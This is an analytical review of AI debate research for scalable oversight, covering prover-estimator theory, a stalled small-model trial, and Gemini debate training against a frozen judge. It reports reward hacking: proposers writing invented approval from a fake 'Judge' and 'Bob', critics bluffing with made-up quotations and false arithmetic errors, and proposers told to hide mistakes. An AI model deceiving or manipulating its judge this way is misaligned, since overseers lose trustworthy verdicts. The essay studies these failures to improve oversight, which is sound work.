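If an argument is fragile, the estimator can reject a true claim while making only a small error on each subclaim. Suppose a claim rests on nine subclaims, all of them true, and fails if any one of them is false. The estimator can give each subclaim an independent probability of 0.8, which is off by only 0.2 but implies a probability of about 0.13 for the whole claim (0.8^9). If the claim needs only five of the nine subclaims, the same estimates imply a probability of about 0.98, so errors of this size no longer let the estimator reject it.

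Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the second kind of argument stable. In a later version of their paper, they measure stability with a number ρ. If the estimator is off by at most ε on every subclaim, it can be off by at most ρε on the claim they support. ρ is 9 for the claim that needs all nine subclaims and 9/5 = 1.8 for the claim that needs five, because that claim fails only if at least five subclaims fail.

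The first version of the paper required the error in the claim to be smaller than the largest error in the subclaims. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes objected that this ruled out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. The later version permits such arguments but lowers the reward that an honest prover can count on. With *d* rounds of decomposition, that reward is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), on a scale where the last round is worth up to 1. For three rounds, the reward is about 0.095 when ρ is 1.8 and about 0.00015 when ρ is 9.

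The theory gives two guarantees. Completeness means that a prover that can correctly answer every subclaim, and has a stable argument, can earn at least a certain amount, the honest reward, against any estimator. Soundness means that for any prover there is an estimator, with only modestly more computing power, that can hold the prover's average reward to roughly the honest reward times the share of questions it answers correctly. A prover that is right on 60% of questions would get at most about 60% of what a fully honest one could get. An honest prover with an unstable argument may lose, because completeness requires stability. Soundness holds even for unstable arguments, so a dishonest prover doesn't gain by making its argument unstable.

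Both guarantees concern which strategies exist, not how to find them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove soundness by constructing the estimator through a form of gradient descent, but they point out that nobody could run this procedure, because every step needs the true answers. The estimator's size also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so that number has to stay small. They estimate that training needs about ρ^*d* debates before it gets a useful signal. In the nine-subclaim example with three rounds, the stable argument needs about 6 debates, while the fragile one needs 729, which is no better than picking subclaims at random.

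Barnes was impressed by the technical work, but didn't think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, the difficulty was always telling honest complicated arguments from dishonest ones. A protocol can be safe if it rejects every argument that might be obfuscated, but it will also reject honest arguments that nobody can make stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving accept that they haven't settled how often stable arguments exist in practice.

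### When fifty-fifty is a fair answer

An estimator that answers 0.5 may be doing what it should. Take the false claim F again, which the prover has split into A and "if A, then F". If neither side knows whether A is true, the estimator should give A a probability of 0.5. Its probability for the second part should be 0 if A is true and 1 if A is false. The two parts are then never both true, which is consistent with an opening probability of 0 for F. The prover can't guess better than chance whether 0.5 is too high or too low, so it gains nothing on average by pursuing A.

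If the estimator ignored the dependence and gave both parts 0.5, its probabilities would imply that F is true a quarter of the time. The prover could then say that the opening estimate of 0 was too low and gain 0.25 on average, even though F is false.

With more subclaims, the right probability for each moves away from 0.5. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which, the estimator should give each a probability of 0.9. A prover that chooses one to pursue will usually pick a true one, where the estimator is off by only 0.1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this case to show how an estimator can defeat an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw.

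Whether an estimate of 0.5 is legitimate therefore depends on what the prover knows. If the prover can tell that A is true, it says 0.5 is too low and earns a reward of 0.5 when the judge agrees. For subclaims about a text that both models can read, 0.5 is legitimate only if the text doesn't settle the subclaim or neither model can work out what the text says.

### Guan and Hou's trial

Guan and Hou used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. They turned each question into the claim that a particular option was the right answer. They trained separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters, as the prover and the estimator. The estimator had the passage in its prompt. In place of the human judge, they used two much stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, as an "oracle". The oracle checked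 each final subclaim several times, and they took the majority answer.

Training ran for up to 100 iterations. In each iteration, the models debated every claim in a batch three times, then Guan and Hou updated the estimator to lower its Brier score against the oracle's labels. On every fifth iteration, they also updated the prover with GRPO and a KL penalty. This schedule follows Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who recommend several estimator updates per prover update so that the prover always faces an opponent that has adapted to it.

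For comparison, Guan and Hou ran debates on 300 held-out questions without updating either model. The Brier score varied widely. In a few debates the estimator failed to give a valid probability, and these appeared as perfect scores of zero.

Training made little difference. The estimator's Brier score avoided some of the highest spikes early on, but it stayed noisy and didn't steadily improve. The estimator's accuracy, averaged over five iterations, stayed close to 0.6. The paper doesn't give the share of subclaims that were true, so 0.6 may be no better than giving the same answer every time.

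The prover's average reward was mostly negative, with a few brief positive spikes. Its KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far its behaviour has drifted, stayed almost perfectly flat. A working run looks different. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning with rewards from formal verification drifted gradually away from its starting point. Guan and Hou say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much like their trained one.

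They also tried Llama models with three and eight billion parameters. The larger one needed 200 gigabytes of graphics memory and took four days for 120 iterations. The estimator's Brier score still fluctuated heavily in both runs, and the prover's reward stayed near zero.

The sample debate comes from the trained three-billion-parameter model. The first subclaim doesn't represent the main claim, and the final one has no direct connection to the first. The estimator's probability is close to 0.5 at every level.

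Guan and Hou describe two baselines trained from the same model, one that answers directly and one that uses conventional debate, where a challenger picks the subclaim to attack. They say they computed accuracy on held-out questions separately, but they report no results for either baseline and no final accuracy for the prover–estimator model, so the only comparison is with the untrained models. The trial is evidence that learning stalled, but it doesn't show whether the debates made the answers better or worse.

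### A reward that is the same for every subclaim

An undecided estimator can be enough to stop the prover from learning if the prover's reward has the wrong form. Suppose the reward is the squared error of the estimator's probability for the subclaim the prover picks, which is meant to reward finding mistakes. If the estimator gives every subclaim 0.5, a true subclaim has a squared error of (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25, and a false one has a squared error of (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25. The reward therefore doesn't favor false subclaims over true ones, or relevant subclaims over pointless ones. Every response in a GRPO group gets the same reward, so every advantage is zero.

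For any estimate *p*, the squared error on a false subclaim minus the squared error on a true one is *p*² − (1 − *p*)², which simplifies to 2*p* − 1. So the difference shrinks to zero as the estimate approaches 0.5.

The original reward, which the prover earns by naming the direction of the error, doesn't have this problem. The table compares the two rewards when the oracle decides the subclaim directly. A prover that names the wrong direction loses as much as it would have gained by naming the right one.

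| Estimate | Squared error, true subclaim | Squared error, false subclaim | Right direction, true subclaim | Right direction, false subclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

When the estimate is 0.5, a prover gets a reward of 0.5 for naming the right direction and −0.5 for naming the wrong one. If four of eight sampled responses call the estimate too low and the other four call it too high, one group has an advantage of 1 and the other has an advantage of −1. The prover can learn from this if it can sometimes tell which subclaims are true. Otherwise its reward will average zero, which is the intended result in the theory.

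The direction reward still needs a judge at the end. In the earlier rounds, *z* comes from the estimator's own probabilities. If those are always 0.5 and the rule is a majority vote among an odd number of subclaims, *z* is 1 half the time regardless of the truth, so the prover earns nothing on average from either direction. All the information then has to come from the last round.

The flat reward may have contributed to the stall in the trial. Guan and Hou don't give a formula for the prover's reward. They say that it encouraged the prover to raise subclaims on which the estimator was miscalibrated and to reach correct final answers, and their list of moves has no step where the prover names a direction. But the reward can't have been squared error alone, because squared error is never negative and the prover's average reward was mostly negative.

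The estimator can't have answered 0.5 every time, because its Brier score would then have been 0.25 in every debate, and the printed curves swing widely. Some of the swings may come from debates with invalid probabilities. Still, the sample is only one debate, so the flat reward is a good explanation for debates like it but a less convincing one for a whole run.

### Where the trial departs from the original protocol

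Brown-Cohen and Irving had warned that the protocol as written might be too restrictive for a working training algorithm, and they listed four features that experimenters should try to keep. Guan and Hou kept three of them, at least in outline. The prover both splits the claims and chooses which one to pursue next, the judge decides directly in the last round, and training aims for a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds as well as it can.

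The remaining feature is the reward in each round for predicting whether the estimator's new probabilities will be higher or lower than its old ones. Guan and Hou replaced this with rewards based on the oracle's labels. They don't mention increasing the weight from round to round, which in the original stops a dishonest estimator from gaining an advantage by delaying.

They also changed the estimator's objective. In the original game, the estimator wins whatever the prover loses, so it has to be right about the things this particular prover could exploit. In the trial, it minimised its average squared error over labelled subclaims, so it could still take the safe but uninformative option described earlier and state the base rate every time.

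Stability, originally a property of the argument, also changed meaning. Guan and Hou say they reflected it by having the oracle check each final subclaim several times and take a majority vote. This can remove some of the oracle's random errors, but it doesn't fix an argument that fails when one subclaim is wrong, or one whose subclaims have little to do with the claim.

### Was the honest strategy impossible to learn?

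Guan and Hou interpret their results as a mismatch between incentives and optimisation. They argue that gradient-based training may not reach an equilibrium that rewards honesty. They describe the failures as structural, not as artefacts of scale or of their implementation of the protocol.

The general idea is reasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof relies on an estimator that nobody could construct in the way they describe. Lechner and colleagues go further. They model debate as a learning problem and show that, in some cases, opposing debaters can't learn at all, while cooperating debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes. However, the trial's result has much simpler explanations.

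The prover had so little training that a flat KL curve is unsurprising, whatever the incentives were. It was updated once every five iterations, or 20 times in 100 iterations, and 24 times in the longer run if the schedule was the same. By comparison, the Llama model that Rahman and colleagues trained on only eight problems took 55 steps to get close to its maximum reward. Guan and Hou don't report the learning rate or the strength of the KL penalty, either of which could also have kept the prover near its starting point.

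The models were also very weak for the task. Completeness applies to a prover that can correctly answer every subclaim it raises. A model with one billion parameters, reading a passage of several thousand words, may not be able to do this for any claim worth debating. If the prover doesn't know which subclaims are true, the original theory also predicts a reward close to zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues even suggest using the prover's average reward to check whether training has worked, because it should fall below a known threshold when the models can't break their arguments into stable subclaims that they can answer. By that standard, a low reward could mean that the protocol had correctly found the prover to be incompetent. (The trial's different reward makes this hard to confirm.)

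The larger models did no better, but this doesn't clearly support Guan and Hou, because those runs were also short and the three-billion-parameter model still wrote subclaims that didn't follow from one another. When the last subclaim has nothing to do with the main claim, the prover can't learn whether its answer was right, even from a perfect verdict on that subclaim. Guan and Hou also describe the oracle's rewards as noisy and only weakly correlated with correctness, although they don't give a rate of agreement.

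The estimator's failure is the hardest part to explain as a problem of incentives. Guan and Hou trained it directly on labelled examples, not through a game, and updated it in every iteration. The prover hardly changed, so the estimator didn't have to keep adapting to it. If an estimator can't improve under these conditions, the cause is probably that the labels are too noisy, the subclaims are too vague or the estimator has too little capacity, and it would probably have had the same trouble outside a debate.

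Guan and Hou give inconsistent accounts of the failure. In the limitations section, they say that small models, shallow debates and a lack of supervision over the subclaims probably contributed to it. In the abstract, they say that the agents settled into degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover barely changed from its starting point, so it didn't settle into a new strategy. The abstract also mentions an analysis of the models' internal representations that doesn't appear in the body of the paper. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they never built a test with deliberately hidden flaws, so the trial doesn't address the problem that the protocol was designed to solve.

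A fair test of their hypothesis would need a prover that can write sensible subclaims, an estimator that can tell many of the true ones from the false ones, and enough updates for the prover to change. If honesty still failed to emerge, the incentives or the training dynamics would be much more likely causes.

### Training the parts one at a time

Guan and Hou's own proposals for future work would provide most of this. They recommend fixing the components in order before training them together.

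They would begin with the oracle, using a small set of subclaims that a program can check, such as whether a quotation appears in the passage. They would then collect the prover's subclaims without reinforcement learning, measure their coherence and filter them. One possible filter is to test whether a claim and its subclaim are logically related.

They would train the estimator only after that, offline on the filtered subclaims, until its Brier score improved on subclaims it hadn't seen. They would then freeze the estimator, run the prover against it, and compare free-form subclaims with a restricted format in which each subclaim has required fields and a set type, such as a quotation or a contradiction. Next, they would resume joint training, with many estimator steps for each prover step and a lower learning rate for the prover. They would leave tests with hidden flaws and deep debates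 until last.

This order is practical because we can see whether each stage has failed. If the estimator can't learn from clean labels, there is no point in spending four days testing whether a prover can learn from the estimator. The estimator's target needs to be chosen carefully, though, because a Brier score can improve through better calibration alone, which wouldn't help the prover.

A frozen estimator is also only a temporary opponent, because the estimator in the soundness proof is a response to one particular prover. Once the prover changes, it may find subclaims on which the old estimator is reliably wrong, and the estimator then has to learn again. The plan therefore still includes joint training, which would be the first proper test of Guan and Hou's worry about learnability.

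### A version without probabilities

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that avoids the estimator's problem by not asking for probabilities. The first debater splits a claim into subclaims and states which of them are true. The second debater can either win the debate by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or choose a subclaim to pursue.

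Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that holds if most of the published papers in a field support it. The first debater says that two-thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of the papers must be mislabelled. The second debater can therefore pick one of the supposedly supportive papers at random, with at least a one-in-four chance (1/6 divided by 2/3) that it is mislabelled. If the first debater instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn it, and the second debater wins by pointing this out.

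The stability condition is the same as before, and ρ is 4 in the two-thirds example. Over *d* levels, the second debater catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only returns answers.

The new protocol reduces how much each side has to know about the other. In the older protocol, the estimator's winning strategy can depend on the prover's strategy in complicated ways. In the new one, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does, and the second debater only needs to follow a fixed sampling rule. Li and colleagues say that dominant strategies are much easier to train for in practice than Stackelberg equilibria. This lends some support to Guan and Hou's suspicion about the older protocol, although it is a general remark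 in a theoretical paper, not an experimental result.

The new rules wouldn't have saved the trial. The one-in-four chance exists only if the subclaims determine whether the claim is true and the judge recognises a false subclaim when the debate reaches it. The drifting subclaims in Guan and Hou's sample debate would have been as useless to a second debater picking at random as they were to the estimator.

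## Debate training with Gemini models and a weaker, frozen judge

Guan and Hou's models hardly changed during training, so their trial provided little evidence about what either side learns from a working debate. Kenton and colleagues ran debate training with much larger models at Google DeepMind, and both the proposer and the critic improved for a while before levelling off. They then trained the critic separately and found that it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn to convince the judge.

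### Models, protocols and judge

The model being trained was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses). The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller public model. The problems came from a proprietary collection and were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for school students. Kenton and colleagues trained on half of the problems and kept the other half for validation.

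Before training, the policy solved slightly fewer of the validation problems than the judge, which could solve 66.7% on its own. The policy overtook the judge after a small amount of training, and from then on the judge was grading a model that was better at the task.

The paper calls the proposer Alice and the critic Bob, and names its protocols after the order in which they write. In protocol A, the judge sees only the proposer's solution, which makes it the RLAIF baseline. In AB, the critic replies to the solution, and in ABA the proposer then writes a rebuttal. Both players can reason privately at any length, but the judge reads only their visible responses. The judge is instructed to rule on the proposer's final answer, ignore persuasive language and bear in mind that the critic looks for flaws even in correct solutions.

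To train the critic, the algorithm takes one solution, samples several critiques of it, and has the judge give a verdict after each one. To train the proposer, it samples several solutions and one critique of each. In AB, each role gets about half of the batch. The algorithm is proprietary, so GRPO's formulas may not apply exactly.

### Higher rewards for worse answers

Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising, while its accuracy rose briefly and then fell. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or the absent critic, and by 60% nearly all did.

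In one printed example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile. The boss delivers nine letters in order during the day, and letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer argues that each of the letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, and that letter 9 always comes first, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 may arrive at any point in the afternoon or may already have been typed. The proposer follows its solution with several paragraphs of invented approval, in which "Bob" can't find any flaws and "Judge" calls the logic good. The real judge repeats the proposer's argument and accepts the answer.

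As training went on, the judge also copied the proposer's steps more often instead of checking them, and its visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The judge's parameters were frozen, so both changes came entirely from what the proposer had learned to write.

Kenton and colleagues track the damage with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the judge's verdicts with the answer key:

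MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are correct.

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.69. Later the proposer finds a trick, and the judge accepts all 70 correct answers and 27 of the wrong ones. The average reward has risen from 0.69 to 0.97, but the MCC has dropped to 0.27. The judge's accuracy has fallen only from 87% to 73%, but accepting every answer would give an accuracy of 70%.

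The MCC equals the Youden index, *J*, multiplied by √(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*q*(1 − *q*))), where *p* is the share of answers that are correct and *q* is the share the judge accepts. In the example, *J* falls from 0.7 to 0.1, so the proposer's training signal deteriorates even more than the MCC does. The MCC also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject correct answers, so it helps detect tricks by either player.

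Tricks of this kind carry over easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the data, the RLVR model overfitted badly, earning much higher rewards on the training problems than on new ones. The gap was much smaller for the model trained on the judge's verdicts. They suggest this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, whereas a mathematical skill helps only with certain ones. The same is probably true for a critic, since it can reuse a bluff that works on this judge but has to find the real errors in each new solution.

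Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, saw a similar pattern when training much smaller models, Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school-level mathematics with frozen judges and no critic. With a three-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the share of the 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers to held-out problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. The accepted wrong answers were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake, such as 5 + 8 + 28 = 31, so a model can fool a judge without impersonating anyone.

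### What the critic added

With a critic in the training loop, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy peaked slightly higher and didn't collapse afterward. Late in training, the proposer still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it didn't show the hacking behaviours seen in the baseline.

| Training | Runs | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
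|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF without a critic (A) | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate (AB) | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate therefore gained 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points between the baseline and RLVR, or about 45%. This share is very uncertain. It would be only about 23% at the lower end of the interval for debate, and the RLVR ceiling comes from a single run whose training reward unexpectedly began to fall about 40% of the way through.

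Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they warn that this is overconfident because they counted several sampled solutions to each problem as independent, although solutions to a hard problem tend to fail together. The published intervals imply that the peaks differ by about three standard errors. If the samples held only a quarter as much information as independent ones, the difference would be 1.5 standard errors and the probability would drop to about 93%. The calculation also leaves out variation between training runs, and the comparison included only seven. The four debate runs weren't repeats of one setting, because three had different word limits for the critic and the fourth had a different prompt. Kenton and colleagues pooled them after checking that their accuracy and training curves were similar.

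The peak is probably the less important result, because each run's peak was identified with the answer key, which wouldn't exist for the tasks debate is meant for. Without a key, a developer would have to guess when to stop training the baseline, and stopping late would hurt its performance.

Two differences in training complicate the comparison of the curves, though. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. The proposer was therefore learning much more slowly per step than in the baseline, and some of the apparent stability could be hacking that developed more slowly. The three baseline runs differ only in their random seed, so none of them tests this. I doubt slower learning explains all of the stability, because the proposer's bad habits were different in kind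 and its accuracy settled at a steady level, but a baseline at the lower learning rate would be an easy and useful control.

Simpler remedies didn't work. Asking the judge which of two solutions was better led to faster hacking than having it grade solutions one at a time. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered the peak and eventually led to worse hacking. In preliminary runs, a frozen critic gave results similar to the baseline or worse. Kenton and colleagues conclude from this that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer.

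### Both players stop improving

Accuracy under debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training, still below the accuracy reached with RLVR. The critic's reward had levelled off earlier, but that alone doesn't show that learning had stopped, because two players who improve at the same pace will each keep winning as often as before.

Kenton and colleagues therefore played each version of the proposer against critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training, and did the same for the critic. Later proposers won more often against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics won more often against a fixed proposer for roughly the first 25%. After those points, the pattern became inconsistent for both, with no clear sign of cycling, where each new strategy beats the last one but loses to an older one.

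These matches compared versions only 5% of training apart, so they could miss slow progress or a longer cycle. Still, their results fit the accuracy curve well. The critic seems to have stopped improving first, and Kenton and colleagues say they don't know why accuracy stalled.

By this stage the critic had settled on two kinds of objection. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, which the judge found convincing, and it quibbled over the wording of the question, for example whether the numbers had to be real. Quibbles won a vote or two out of eight but rarely a majority. Early in training the critic had often conceded that a solution was correct, as its usual prompt told it to. Later it almost never did, because its reward was one minus the proposer's and conceding usually lost.

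### Knowing the truth and convincing the judge

A critic might stop improving because it can't tell which solutions are wrong. To test this, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key in its reward. They did this in two ways.

In the first experiment, called B-judge, the critic judges whether a solution is correct and is rewarded for being right. No other judge is involved. The critic learned to do this reasonably well, including on validation problems.

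In the second, B-convince, the critic earns a reward when the frozen judge reaches the right verdict. It has to defend correct solutions and attack wrong ones, so it never benefits from misleading the judge. The critic's reward rose, but slowly.

The policy could therefore learn to tell right answers from wrong ones on these problems, and Kenton and colleagues attribute the slow progress in B-convince to the difficulty of persuading the judge. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may stick too closely to its first assessment. They leave finding the cause to future work and don't study these critiques in detail.

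The two reward curves can't be compared directly, as they point out, because the tasks are different. In B-convince, a critic that wrote nothing useful would still earn whatever the judge could manage alone. But there is good reason to expect slower learning in B-convince even if the critic's task were equally easy in both. In B-judge, a right assessment always earns 1 and a wrong one always earns 0. In B-convince, the same assessment affects the critic's reward only through its effect on the judge.

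Suppose a helpful critique raises the judge's chance of a right verdict from 65% to 75%. The average of eight independent votes has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so a single comparison between a helpful and an unhelpful critique is not much better than chance. If we again require the difference to be twice its standard error, detecting the improvement takes about 21 critiques of each kind. If the helpful critique adds only two percentage points, it takes about 525.

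The critic's learning therefore depends on how far its critiques move the verdict compared with how much the verdict varies by chance. Stubbornness in the judge reduces the first, and noise increases the second. More votes reduce the noise, so with 64 votes instead of eight, the second case would take about 66 critiques instead of 525. But if the critique had no effect on the verdict, no number of votes would help.

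The instructions to the judge may add another difficulty. The judge is told to rule only on the final answer, so it can accept that the critic has found a flaw and still side with the proposer, since a flawed argument can reach the right number. Kenton and colleagues note that the judge may then have to work out the answer independently. That is much harder than checking one step, and a judge that can't do it has little reason to change its verdict, even if it understands the objection.

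### How to tell noise from stubbornness

Much of the diagnosis could come from votes that the experiment already collects. When several critiques of one solution get different rewards, some of the variance comes from the critiques and some from chance. If a fraction *r* of the eight votes goes to the critic, the chance part is about *r*(1 − *r*)/7, and subtracting its average across the critiques from the total variance of the rewards leaves the part due to the critiques. The chance part would be large with a noisy judge, while both parts would be small with a stubborn one, because nearly all its votes on a solution would agree whatever the critic wrote.

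Votes from training only cover critiques that the critic happened to write. If those were all poor, a judge that reasonably ignored them would seem to ignore all critiques. A better test would take a wrong solution and show the judge three versions of the round, many times each: one without a critique, one with a bluff, and one with a sound objection written from the reference answer. The bluff and the objection should have the same length and tone. These invented rejection rates show what different judges might do.

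| Judge | No critique | Bluff | Sound objection | Repeated votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 40% | 42% | 55% | often disagree |
| Stubborn | 5% | 5% | 8% | nearly always agree |
| Easily swayed | 30% | 85% | 88% | mostly agree |

The same test is needed on correct solutions, where the critic in B-convince has to support the proposer. Reporting the critic's reward separately for correct and wrong solutions would also show which were harder for it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the hard part is getting the judge to accept the truth after a flawed derivation.

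A round from another of their experiments illustrates noise in the judge's verdicts. The question asks for the smallest *n* for which *n* and its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root, each rounded down, are all different. The proposer answers 1024, but the right answer is 4096. The judge first calculates the rounded eighth root as 1, finds a contradiction, and then claims to remember that 1024 is the known answer. It then recalculates the root as about 2.38, finds that the seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2, and correctly rejects the solution. It could easily have voted the other way if it had stopped a few lines earlier.

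*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) suggests how large the noise might be. Two small OpenAI models compared the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority, and it took 11 votes to match the 50-vote majority with 95% probability. But the judges gave the same verdict every time on about a third of the questions and split almost evenly on a few. If Flash Lite behaves like this, whether it is noisy or stubborn may depend on the problem, and the critic gets noisy rewards on some problems and constant ones on others.

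Part of the noise may come from how experimenters sample the judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automatic essay scoring, attributes between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated scores to the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Lowering the temperature would make the judge more consistent but might not improve training, because eight identical votes can only average 0 or 1, while varied votes can distinguish a critique that averages 0.6 from one that averages 0.7.

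A judge that gives the same verdict ten times may still change it at the first objection, so repeating a question doesn't measure how well the judge resists persuasion. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine leading models on tasks such as spotting unsafe content. Repeating or trivially altering the request changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts, while scripted challenges, such as a claim that three reviewers disagreed, changed 25% to 71%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the steadiest model under repetition but the fourth easiest to sway under sustained pressure. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) reports the same contrast. It uses repeated questions and neutral follow-ups to separate chance from persuasion, and this control would also suit the Gemini judge.

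In *Jagged Judges*, verdict changes under pressure almost always lowered accuracy overall. I'm a bit sceptical that plain stubbornness explains B-convince, because judges of this kind often change their verdicts, but in response to the wrong things. However, the tests used deliberately uncertain items and conversational pressure instead of mathematical objections, so Flash Lite may well behave differently when it can check a claim line by line.

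Another experiment could test whether a judge clings to its first assessment. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models for an answer, then asked again without letting them remember the first one. They found that models become more confident in an answer because they chose it, and resist changing it, but also give too much weight to advice that contradicts them. In a similar test here, the judge would first grade the solution without the critique, then read the critique with its own verdict either shown or hidden. If it changed its mind more often when the verdict was hidden, its attachment to that verdict would be part of the problem. If hiding the verdict made no difference, the judge would more likely be failing to understand the objection.

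The most direct test would be to rerun B-convince with many more votes for each critique. A large improvement would suggest that noise was slowing the learning. If learning stayed just as slow, the judge's responses to the critiques would need fixing.

### A weaker judge and an extra rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues also trained against the weakened judge, which had to answer in fewer than fifty words and without reasoning first. They expected this judge to rely more on the debaters.

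Without a critic (A), the proposer hacked the weakened judge faster than the standard one. Adding a critique (AB) made the judge's MCC more stable and raised validation accuracy, and adding a rebuttal after the critique (ABA) improved both further. Training with the weakened judge, a critique and a rebuttal brought the proposer to nearly the same validation accuracy as training with the standard judge and only a critique. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, the rebuttal brought no advantage.

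With the extra round (ABA), the judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's under AB and declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that how fast the judge gets worse may matter more than how good it is, although a lower MCC did slow training. This fits the "rate, not fate" theory of Rad and colleagues, provided that the model's own progress doesn't drive *J* to zero.

The weakened judge was easily swayed, and under AB the critic relied mostly on bluffs. It made up quotations from the solution, accused the proposer of misreading the question, and used bold type and capitals. The critic's valid objections were nearly all about copying mistakes, which a judge can confirm by comparing two lines. The critic learned this kind of checking because even a judge that can't follow mathematics can reward it.

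A rebuttal makes bluffing riskier because the proposer can answer a false claim before the judge votes. In one printed round, the question gives *y* = ¾*x* and *x*^*y* = *y*^*x* and asks about *x* + *y*. The proposer's solution is correct. The critic urges the judge to look very carefully at a derivative but doesn't name an error. The proposer replies that the derivative is standard and restates what it shows, and the judge accepts the solution.

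In some rebuttals, the proposer learned to use capitals and accuse the critic, much as the critic had done. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics under ABA, and the first solutions were better. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative positive result and admit that the later turns weren't what they had hoped for.

It's hard to tell how general this compensation is, because they weakened only one judge, in one way. They say in their abstract that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. That could be due to the judge's own quality or to the gap between the two. Wang tried to separate these explanations by pairing two policies with several judges. How deep the hacking eventually became tracked how well the judge distinguished correct from wrong answers at the start, and within each model family the larger judge was fooled less. In the two comparisons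 planned to test the gap, the judge with the larger lead over its policy was fooled sooner, the opposite of what the gap explanation predicts. But with 12 pairings Wang couldn't formally separate the two explanations, and only one judge was smaller than its policy.

### Players with instructions to mislead

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. Its accuracy was very low at first, and it sometimes wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. Over training it stopped following the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, with or without a critic. Debate again kept the judge more reliable afterwards.

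At first, solving the problem was apparently an easier way to earn reward than deceiving the judge. In the baseline with the weakened judge, the proposer spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore the instruction, and then started hacking.

Kenton and colleagues gave the critic a misleading prompt too, but only with the weakened judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors and kept doing so throughout training because the judge kept believing it. This made the judge's verdicts worse, but the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. A proposer can evidently improve despite a fair number of false criticisms, provided correct solutions still win more often than wrong ones. As they say, these tests are mild, because an instruction in a prompt is much easier to train away than a habit the model has already learned.

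### Why critiques had to be short

All of the debate results depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer text. Kenton and colleagues add in their blog post that accuracy collapsed in these runs.

A critic that always wins would stall training, because neither player can learn from verdicts that never change. A collapse, rather than a stall, suggests that the few remaining differences in reward favoured something other than correctness.

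The critic also has an advantage because it goes second. It can tailor its critique to the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will hold up against any critique. According to the blog post, this is partly desirable, because the aim is to train a proposer whose solutions withstand strong criticism. It becomes a problem when a critique succeeds only because it is long.

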